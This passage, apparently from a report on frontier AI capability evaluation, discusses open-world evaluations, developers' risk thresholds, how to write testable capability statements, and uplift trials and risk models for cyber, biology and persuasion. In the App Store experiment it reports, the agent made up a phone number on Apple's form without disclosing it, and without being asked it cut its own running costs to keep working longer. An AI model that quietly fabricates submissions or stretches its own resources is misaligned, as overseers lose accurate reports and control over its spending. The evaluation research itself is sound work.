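The choice of scientist made a large difference to the list. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed the tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new ones in 46 clusters, including many unusual ones that GPT-4o had not proposed when testing itself. A list from a single scientist therefore depends partly on which tasks that model tends to propose. The search was also still finding new tasks when it stopped. About a fifth of GPT-4o's proposals were new even after 5,000 rounds, so nobody could conclude that the remaining abilities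 were unimportant.

The automatic scoring was slightly generous but agreed fairly well with human judgement overall. It agreed less on the hardest tasks, which is a serious weakness when testing frontier models, because an ability that no earlier model had is likely to appear on those tasks. The experiments also used models from 2024 and text tasks with a single reply, so they could not have shown what a model can do with a computer, a bank account and a week to work.

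*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) uses the term "open-world evaluations" for long, messy tasks in realistic settings, which evaluators judge by reading the record of what the agent did. It identifies five dimensions: how open the setting is, how long and complex the task is, how few tasks there are, whether people may step in, and whether the judgement rests on detailed records or a single score. An evaluation need not be at the far end of all five to count as open-world. One of the paper's examples had agents build a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, inside a closed environment at a cost of about $20,000.

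Letting people step in keeps an unrelated obstacle from ending an evaluation early. If an agent gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, a benchmark records a failure, even though the evaluator wanted to know about something else. An open-world evaluator can clear the obstacle, note that she did so, and see how far the agent gets.

### An agent in the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether an agent could create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were mainly interested in the steps around the programming, such as signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and waiting for review. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw. It had extensive permissions on a virtual Mac, and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The researchers first did two dry runs that stopped short of submission. Setup took about eight hours of human work and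 $50 in model fees.

The evaluators told the agent that it was in an evaluation and that they would count any human help it could have avoided. Knowing about a test might change how a model behaves, but publishing an app would still show that the agent was capable of it.

The agent built a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, completed the forms and submitted the app in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval step or a crash of the harness. The only avoidable intervention came when the agent lost track of where its Apple credentials were. After asking for help, it found a key that let it continue.

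The total cost was about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, which the agent did every five minutes at first. Kapoor and colleagues think changes to the harness could reduce this cost tenfold.

The records also showed behaviour that was not visible in the published app. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up from a range reserved for fiction, although it had asked the researchers for help with its credentials. The researchers suspect that their instructions encouraged it to avoid asking. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and its App Store screenshot had visible formatting errors, so approval was weak evidence of quality.

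The experiment added an item to the list: agents that flood an app store with submissions. A spammer could do the setup once and reuse it for every app. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the risk four weeks before they published. Such a flood would be a nuisance for Apple and its customers, but far less serious than the catastrophes that developers' frameworks address.

The researchers ran the full task only once. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time could still succeed on its only attempt, so a single success shows that the task is possible but says little about the agent's reliability. Single runs also can't rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the run didn't test whether the agent could deal with a rejection. Conditions also change, since an agent that repeats the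 task next year may find an account of this run online.

### Abilities that were on nobody's list

While the agent was waiting for Apple, it cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3, without being asked, by handing the status checks to subagents and keeping shorter daily notes. This ability matters beyond the App Store because an agent that can reduce its own costs can keep working for longer on a stolen or limited budget.

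Evaluators would probably have missed this in a short test, because the agent would have had little to save. They would have needed a task lasting days, a record of spending and someone to read the logs. Even then they could overlook things, because the logs of a long task can be enormous. The fictional phone number went unnoticed until a later review, and Kapoor and colleagues now recommend having a second agent watch for anomalies while the first one works.

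The automated search found that GPT-4o could solve the 17-clue riddle because each new task required so few resources that an odd idea was worth trying. Someone who started from known harms would have had no reason to include a logic puzzle, although keeping many conditions in mind at once is useful for any kind of planning. A set of riddles with steadily more clues would also have found the ability, and would have shown where the model began to fail. An outsider cannot tell in either case whether the developer had trained for the ability.

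### What each approach misses

A search that starts from harms misses abilities whose dangers nobody has foreseen, and its filters remove many abilities whose dangers seem too small or too slow. It also leaves out most of a model's useful abilities. Companies drew up these lists to prevent catastrophes, so an evaluator who wants to know which jobs a model can do, or which work it would speed up, needs a separate list.

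A search that starts from the model can find abilities of both kinds, but it may miss the rare and dangerous ones. Single-reply text tasks will not show whether a model can guide someone through weeks of laboratory work. Finding out requires specialists, equipment and a deliberate decision to test for it. Evaluators also cannot responsibly test whether a model can attack a power grid by having it attack a real one.

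Evaluators can use the results of one search in the other. When the agent got its app published, Kapoor and colleagues asked who might misuse that ability and thought of spammers. Someone who starts with spammers can ask what else they would need, such as a way to deal with rejected apps, and test for that next. The Frontier Model Forum adds that some developers study how people use models after release and consult experts in fields outside the current lists. Customers' use of one model can suggest abilities to look for in the next, but evaluators will still have to think of uses that only the new model makes possible.

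## Writing each capability as a testable statement

An item on such a list, for example "finding unknown flaws in software", is too vague to test. An evaluator has to turn it into a *capability statement*, a claim specific enough that a test could disprove it. A full statement has eight parts: who acts, what they achieve, against what target, with which tools and access, with how much time and money, how often they succeed, what they could have done without the model, and what help they still need from other people.

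The AI company Magic came closer to a testable statement than most developers when it set its threshold for cyber attacks in 2024. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists it with other developers' thresholds. One of Magic's conditions is that a malicious person who has the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, and who has three months and $1 million of computing, has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

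Magic specifies the actor, the time and the money. If the actor isn't specified, an evaluator could give the model to a professional and credit it with the professional's own skills, or give it to a beginner and miss what a professional could do with it. If time and money aren't limited, one evaluator might stop after an afternoon while another spends more than any criminal has, and both could claim to have tested the same capability.

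The outcome and the target are much less specific. "Breaking critical infrastructure" could mean taking a water company's billing system offline for an hour or cutting off a city's water for a week, and a developer could conclude that the model has the capability or lacks it by choosing which one to test. Magic also doesn't specify the tools and access. A student who starts with an engineer's password has far less to do than one who starts from the public internet.

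A "substantial chance" could mean 10% or 60%. Even 10% may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, so a statement should give the success rate for one attempt and the number of attempts the attacker gets.

Another of Magic's conditions sets a baseline by requiring the model to cut an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold. The undergraduate condition has no baseline, so a model could meet it without adding anything to what the student could already do. It also doesn't specify whether the student works alone. If an expert tells a stuck model which of three leads to follow, the test measures the model and the expert together.

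Statements about useful abilities need the same eight parts. "Helps small businesses with their accounts" could become a statement that a shop owner without training can prepare a correct tax return in a day with the model's help, compared with what she can do with ordinary accounting software.

### Working back from the harm

To fill in the parts of a statement about harm, an evaluator can first specify the outcome, then lay out the threat pathway that leads to it, find the bottleneck, and ask whether the model removes that bottleneck. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a similar method to set its "critical capability levels". It analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifies the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm.

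Long-running fraud is a good example, and Meta has a threshold for it. Suppose the outcome is one swindler taking $10 million from a thousand people in a year. He has to find the victims, win their trust over weeks of conversation, keep his accounts open on several platforms, and move the money before a bank stops him. The conversations are probably his bottleneck, because one person can keep up only so many. A model that can hold a thousand convincing conversations at once would remove that bottleneck. Moving the money would then become the bottleneck, and a test of the model's conversation would not measure whether it could help with that.

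The bottleneck also depends on the actor. A criminal gang with a hundred people on the phones can already hold the conversations, so the same model would save it wages but not enable a new kind of fraud.

CSIS illustrates this difference with ladders and gates. A *gate* is the point beyond which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The actor's *ladder* is everything they can use to reach it, such as expertise, money, materials, access and staff. Actors start with different parts of the ladder already built, and AI can add some of the missing rungs. The gate's height represents how hard it is for the actor to reach, not how bad the harm would be.

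CSIS describes an experiment, published in August 2026, in which AI models trained on genetic sequences proposed thousands of genomes for viruses that kill bacteria. The researchers made and tested nearly 300 and obtained 16 working viruses. The models provided a new capability, but the work also required experts, specially tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A well-equipped laboratory might lack only the capability that AI provides, while a novice would still lack most of what the work requires.

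CSIS recommends that evaluators measure six things:

1. the harmful outcome, and the threshold at which it counts
2. the actor, and what he already has
3. the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens
4. the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
5. the human help and physical obstacles that remain
6. whether the same ability could also strengthen the defence.

The sixth matters for the decision to release a model, but it doesn't affect whether a capability statement is true, so it belongs beside the statement. CSIS does not separately ask for a budget or a success rate. The picture also makes feasibility look binary, since the actor either reaches the gate or doesn't. But a 5% chance of success is very different from a 70% chance, and an evaluator who draws a gate still has to choose what chance of success counts as reaching it.

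### What developers' thresholds specify

Developers mostly set their thresholds in terms of capability. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) presents this as a compromise between thresholds based on training compute and thresholds based on risk. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The probability and size of harm are closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate them reliably for frontier AI. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely connected to harm than computing power, although capability thresholds don't account for how people will use the system after release.

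A threshold can be precise without describing what anyone could do with the model. In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity figures also don't specify an actor or outcome, so an evaluator would still need other tests to find out what harm had become possible.

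The table compares six thresholds that describe outcomes. According to METR, OpenAI's *High* level covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, while *Critical* covers capabilities that create qualitatively new routes. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for new ones (CB-2).

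| Threshold | Actor | Outcome | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High (cyber) | Not stated | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks | Existing bottlenecks |
| OpenAI Critical (cyber) | The model, with tools in one of two versions | Exploits unknown flaws in many protected systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Not stated |
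| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Develop and use a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19, or more | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google, CBRN level 1 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) | People with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
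| Google, cyber level 1 | Not stated | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

None of the six gives a success rate or a time limit. CB-2 is the most complete, mainly because Anthropic defines the team, the severity and the baseline in footnotes. It also includes the bottleneck, the need to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Earlier wording focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies. Anthropic changed the wording in May 2026 to reflect the threat more closely.

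Naming the specialist lets evaluators test whether a capable team with the model does as well on harmless stand-in tasks as a team with such a specialist. But they cannot safely test the complete pathway, so they have to use results from separate steps to argue about the whole. They must also decide how close the two teams' results have to be before the model counts as a substitute.

Google's thresholds leave more to judgement. Google gives no number for "severe scale", and its CBRN threshold refers to "reference scenarios" without describing them. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Its threshold for automating AI research is easier to check, because a model must be able to do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

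### OpenAI's Critical threshold, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's April 2025 definition of Critical cyber capability has two conditions, and a model has to meet only one of them. A *zero-day* is a flaw unknown to the people who could repair it.

| Phrase | Can a test settle it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "tool-augmented model" | Yes | Evaluators can list the tools they provided. |
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Mostly | An exploit works or it doesn't. Evaluators can check public records for the flaw, though someone may have kept it secret. |
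| "of all severity levels" | Only after a choice | The model might need one flaw at every level, or might only need to find flaws whatever their level. |
| "many" | No | Three systems might be enough, or thirty. |
| "hardened" | No | Protection is a matter of degree, and OpenAI sets no minimum. |
| "real-world critical systems" | Partly | A made-up program doesn't count, but people can disagree about which real systems are critical. |
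| "without human intervention" | Yes | Evaluators can read the log and count the times a person stepped in. |
| "novel strategies" | No | Experts may disagree about whether a familiar set of steps in a new order is novel. |
| "only a high-level desired goal" | Mostly | Anyone can read the instructions, though a detailed goal may contain hints. |

Two evaluators could therefore agree on every result and still disagree about whether a model is Critical. If the model finds exploits in four well-maintained programs, one evaluator might count those as "many hardened" systems, while the other might require ten and consider two of the four poorly protected.

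The word "can" is also imprecise. It applies both to a model that finds one working exploit in a thousand attempts and to a model that succeeds every time. It also sets no cost limit, although far fewer people can afford an exploit that costs $50 million in computing than one that costs $500.

When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model Astra met the threshold, it gave a plain-language explanation that differed from the original definition. "Without human intervention" became "without a person guiding each step". If a person corrected the model once in a hundred steps, the run would fit the explanation but not the original definition. The explanation also dropped the references to severity levels and critical systems. OpenAI may have meant only to simplify, but a reader who sees just the explanation would think the threshold was easier to meet than it is.

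Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. That is a weaker finding than a confirmed capability, but acting on it is reasonable when the wording leaves so much to judgement.

The High cyber threshold has a different problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, calls the threshold vague and points out that it depends on automation. A model could make human attackers far more effective before it automated anything. A model that let ten criminals do the work of a hundred would be dangerous, but an evaluator looking for complete automation could miss it.

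### How outsiders have rated the thresholds

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and are grouped into risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. The raters gave quotations and reasons for each score so that others could check it.

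Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion, which gave 54%. A company at the median could therefore have tripled its score by copying what its competitors already did.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its *risk tolerance*, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. These scores are more relevant here than the totals because most of the criteria concern matters other than wording, such as audits and who makes decisions. A company could therefore have a low total even if its thresholds were well written.

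The raters assessed whether the documents contained commitments, not whether companies kept them. Scoring also involved judgement, and one of the raters, Siméon Campos, had helped write the proposal behind the criteria. Anthropic and Google have since changed their frameworks, so their scores apply to earlier versions.

Jackson and colleagues looked specifically at cyber thresholds in January 2026. They object to words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant", which let a developer move the threshold without changing the text. They also object to treating a model as dangerous above a line and safe below it, because probabilities are standard in risk management elsewhere. (They propose a quantitative model of risk instead.)

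They also object that thresholds mix the model's ability with its surroundings. If a developer finds that a model cannot automate attacks on hardened targets, that might be true when a novice uses the model but not when an expert combines it with his own tools. Jackson and colleagues worry that developers will underestimate risk by testing without such an expert. A capability statement addresses this by naming the actor and tools, so an evaluator can write one for the novice and another for the expert.

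Some companies have put numbers in their thresholds. Meta's threshold for finding software flaws refers to flaws that would take expert human teams a month or more on average to find. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. They worked from published documents, so companies may have more exact definitions in private, but outsiders cannot use those to check a company's decision.

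### Comparing with no AI or with existing AI

Developers disagree about the baseline. Jackson and colleagues argue that comparing each model with earlier ones makes rising risk look normal. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing a harmful task with a search engine, and five successive models each add two percentage points. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase over the previous model, even though the novice's chance has risen from 2% to 12%.

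Comparing a model with having no AI can overstate the effect of releasing it. By that comparison, the fifth model adds ten percentage points to the novice's chance, but if its developer withheld it, the novice would use the fourth model and still have a 10% chance. A capability statement should therefore give the increase over having no AI and the increase over models already available. Governments may need the first figure because it measures how much AI has changed the risk in total. A developer deciding on a release also needs the second, which measures how much withholding that model would reduce the risk.

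Several current thresholds already use an older baseline. Google's baseline is no generative AI, Anthropic's for CB-2 is the best models of 2023, and OpenAI's for its High biology threshold is the tools of 2021. A company can still compare its model with competitors' models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At that stage, Google may take into account that another public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards, because releasing its own model would then probably add little risk.

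That reasoning may be correct for each company and still produce a bad result for the industry. Once one company has released a dangerous model, the others can all argue that they are adding little risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. Anthropic defends the comparison by arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Its policy requires it to acknowledge significant total risk even when its own contribution is small. If the comparison with competitors is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, must approve the risk report.

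An old baseline is also hard to test. Web searches today may return answers written by AI, so a control group limited to the tools of 2021 needs a search engine without those answers. Participants may also remember things they learned from a chatbot, and no experiment can remove that knowledge.

The newer baseline also has a problem, because it assumes that the existing model will remain available. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

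### The case for broad wording

Developers have reasons for leaving thresholds broad. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because developers can apply them to different models and contexts while the science is young. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument for safety instead, and accepts that people may disagree about what counts as a good one. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that discretion may be practical when the technology is so uncertain.

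A narrow threshold can miss the danger it was written for. If OpenAI had defined Critical as ten working exploits in one named operating system, a model that found nine there and fifty in hospital software would not have counted as Critical. A developer under commercial pressure might also adjust a model until it scored just below the threshold. Jackson and colleagues add that thresholds about spectacular attacks can distract from common ones, such as phishing, where AI may cause more immediate harm.

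But broad wording makes it difficult to show that a model is *below* a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Readers then found the next version of the policy ambiguous, because it described compressing two years of AI progress into one, which could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress. The two can differ because twice as much research work may not produce twice as much progress.

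The law also limits how vague a company can be. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

A developer can keep the threshold broad and write several narrow capability statements under it before testing begins. For OpenAI's Critical threshold, one statement might cover hospital software and another industrial controllers, each specifying a number of systems and a success rate. If one statement proved false, the model might still be Critical for another reason. But outsiders would know what the company had tested and which results it had agreed in advance to count.

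### From a launch phrase to a statement

To turn "our strongest model for cybersecurity" into a capability statement, an evaluator has to choose an outcome and work back from it. Suppose she is worried about small-time criminals who buy stolen passwords and use them to take company data. She might write:

> A person with two years' experience in IT support and no training in attacking networks can use this model to copy a marked file from the finance server of a company network. The network has 40 machines, current security updates and two defenders on duty. The person starts with an ordinary employee's password. The model has a terminal, and its cyber filters are off. The person gets one 24-hour attempt, $2,000 in model fees and no help from anyone else. At least half of such people succeed. Fewer than one in five would succeed with the best model already on sale, and fewer than one in ten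 with no AI.

The numbers here are illustrative. A real evaluator would take them from the threat pathway, for instance by finding out what such criminals can afford and how well companies of this size defend themselves. She would run the test on a *cyber range*, a simulated network where people can try attacks safely.

Three successes among 20 people who fit the description would refute the statement. If half of such people could succeed, three or fewer successes would happen only about 0.13% of the time. Six successes would be weaker evidence against the statement, since six or fewer would happen about 6% of the time. The evaluator needs 20 different people, because 20 attempts by the same person would mostly show how good that person is.

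Three successes would still mean that about one person in seven got the file, and the developer should report that too. A professional attacker might do much better with the same model, but the developer would have to state and test that claim separately.

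## Estimating what the capability can cause

Suppose a test confirmed that half of all people with two years in IT support could use a model to steal a file from a company's finance server. Nobody would know how many such people would try, how often, or how much damage each theft would do. Evaluators have two methods for estimating the effects of a model's release from what the model can do. In a trial, they give the model to some people and not to others, and compare what the two groups achieve. In a risk model, they estimate how many people will try, how often, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much damage each success would do, and multiply these estimates.

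A trial measures uplift directly, but only for the people, tasks and AI models in it, and researchers cannot recruit hostile intelligence officers as participants. A risk model can cover those officers, but most of its numbers come from expert judgement.

### Novices in a laboratory

Few researchers have tested uplift in a working biology laboratory. An early pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), gave a small number of people with no laboratory experience either the internet alone or the internet and an AI system. From June to August 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the far larger trial mentioned earlier, which they reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI models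 (77 people).

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a protocol, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

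Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped, but it may have made no difference or slightly reduced the chance of success, and it is unlikely to have tripled it. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report. But the AI group had higher completion rates at 21 of the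 22 steps they tracked, which is hard to explain if AI didn't help.

The trial was likely to detect only a large effect. Its designers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but the tasks proved much harder. At the success rates observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, so the trial would probably have missed a model that nearly doubled the number of novices who finish. It is good evidence against an effect as large as its designers expected, which would have produced about 31 successes in the AI group instead of four.

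### Why writing a protocol is different

The effect on protocol writing was much larger. In the AI Security Institute's study, mentioned earlier, a model multiplied novices' odds of success by 4.7. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes this as "almost five times more likely", but odds are different from probability. If 20% of novices succeed without a model, their odds are one to four. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

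Both findings can be true because writing a protocol is only one part of the work. Suppose a model raises the share of novices who can write a feasible protocol from 10% to 34%, which is 4.7 times the odds, and 5% of those with a feasible protocol can carry it out. The share who complete the whole job then rises from 0.5% to 1.7%. In groups the size of Hong's, that would mean zero or one success without the model and one or two with it. The trial would almost certainly not have detected this difference, even though the novices' chances had more than tripled.

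The models may also have been of limited help with hands-on laboratory work. They gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy culture looks like. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that a model needs far more than knowledge to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher provides.

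Transformer mentions internal AISI studies in which novices with AI access succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. Their success shows uplift only if they would have failed without AI. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult for beginners, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at it.

The AI models in the trial are now old. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. GPT-6 Astra came out about a year later. People may also have become better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

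The researchers supplied both groups with a laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. A novice working alone would have no such help, so even 5% probably overstates that person's chances.

### Persuasion and real money

Persuasion is easier to test because a conversation takes minutes and can happen entirely on a screen. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed the position by text with an AI model or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

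| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points above the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best of 1,154 laypeople in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers coached them by letting them practise against the AI and showing them what it would have said at any point in their old conversations.

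Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate ones. A developer could therefore make a product less persuasive by limiting the length and speed of its replies, without changing the model.

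In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The money was real, but participants had just received it from the researchers and may have given it away more easily than their own wages. The canvassers had to type, and they might do better face to face.

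Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. This decline matters less to a swindler, who needs a victim to believe him for only an afternoon, than to a political party, which needs the effect to last until election day or has to repeat the conversation.

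The participants were also paid volunteers who usually talked for 10 to 14 minutes. Predicting votes or donations outside the study requires estimating how many people would have such a conversation unpaid, and how often. The experiments were not designed to measure either.

### Chaining estimates together

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, show how to combine such estimates. Their basic calculation is

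expected yearly harm = N × A × p × D

where N is the number of people or groups who attempt the harm, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average damage per success.

If an attack needs several steps, the chance of success, p, is the chance of completing the first step times the chance of completing the second given success at the first, and so on. Small improvements at each step therefore compound. An attacker with a 50% chance at each of five steps succeeds about 3% of the time. If a model raises each chance to 60%, the attacker succeeds about 8% of the time.

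In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cyber attacks. They chose nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Then they used incident reports, crime statistics and expert reviews to estimate the yearly harm without AI.

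Adding AI to the estimate required a link between benchmark results and the chance of success in a real attack. Experts considered selected tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, which has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. For each task, they assumed it was the hardest a model could solve, then estimated how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to complete a given step of the attack. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those values. The experts then discussed their reasons and revised their answers.

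Finally, a computer picked an expert at random, drew one value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and calculated the yearly harm. It repeated this many times to produce a spread of possible totals. This technique is called Monte Carlo simulation.

The cyber report separates three kinds of uplift.

| Kind of uplift | What it measures | Result for the best AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Chance that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the chance without it | Rose in seven of the nine scenarios |
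| Volume | Number of attacks per year with AI, divided by the number without it | Rose most for amateur phishing and for data theft with bought passwords |
| Target | Whether attackers can move on to larger or better-defended victims | No clear sign for ransomware, mixed for infrastructure |

Target uplift has no simple formula. Murray and colleagues looked for it by comparing estimates of attacks on small and large victims. The estimated number of ransomware groups attacking small companies rose, but the number attacking large ones barely changed. In the infrastructure estimates, more attackers turned to large sites, but successful attacks rose less there than at small sites.

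Total expected harm rose in seven scenarios and fell in two, top-level espionage and ransomware against large companies. The falls are probably misleading. Human experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts. The simulated experts sometimes gave much narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values and lowered the average.

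In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts' estimate of the increase in harm was in places more than ten times the simulated experts'. The other eight results could therefore be far too low. The human experts made mistakes too, and one gave an estimate for attacks with AI that was only a third of the baseline. The largest uplift was in amateur phishing, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so that result is based on how well AI solves technical puzzles. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

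### From $20 million to $90 million

The estimated damage is sensitive to its inputs. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt two ransomware attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. That makes four successes and $20 million in damage a year. If 150 groups make three attempts each after a new model comes out, and 4% succeed, there are 18 successes and $90 million in damage.

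| | Attempts per year | Success rate | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 200 | 2% | $20 million |
| More attempts only | 450 | 2% | $45 million |
| Better success rate only | 200 | 4% | $40 million |
| Both | 450 | 4% | $90 million |

Volume uplift is 450 divided by 200, or 2.25. Efficacy uplift is 4% divided by 2%, or 2. Their product is the 4.5-fold rise in damage. The extra attempts alone add $25 million, and the better success rate alone adds $20 million. The remaining $25 million of the increase arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often. A defender who prevented either change would therefore avoid more damage than that change causes on its own.

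The success rate after release is a guess. If the experts think it could be between 1% and 8%, the yearly damage could be between $22.5 million and $180 million. At the low end, the model would hardly make a difference.

Rare disasters can matter even more. Suppose 99 successful attacks in 100 cost $5 million, but one costs $1 billion because it shuts down a supplier that thousands of companies use. The average damage per success is then about $15 million, and the yearly total after release is about $269 million instead of $90 million. Experts who estimate damage by thinking of a typical attack will miss this, so Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme cases separately.

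The ratio is less sensitive than the total to errors in estimated damage. If the average damage per attack is three times higher than estimated both before and after release, both totals triple but the increase is still 4.5-fold. An evaluator who trusts her estimates of attempts and success rates can therefore give a useful estimate of the relative increase even when she has little idea how much damage an attack does.

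### Revising the estimate

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which each *node* is a variable, such as the quality of an AI-written message, and each arrow, or *edge*, shows that one variable affects another. Each edge has a probability attached. When new evidence changes one node, the network recalculates the others. Murray and colleagues used a simple Bayesian network for their calculations. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed using such networks more widely to set cyber risk thresholds, with phishing as their example.

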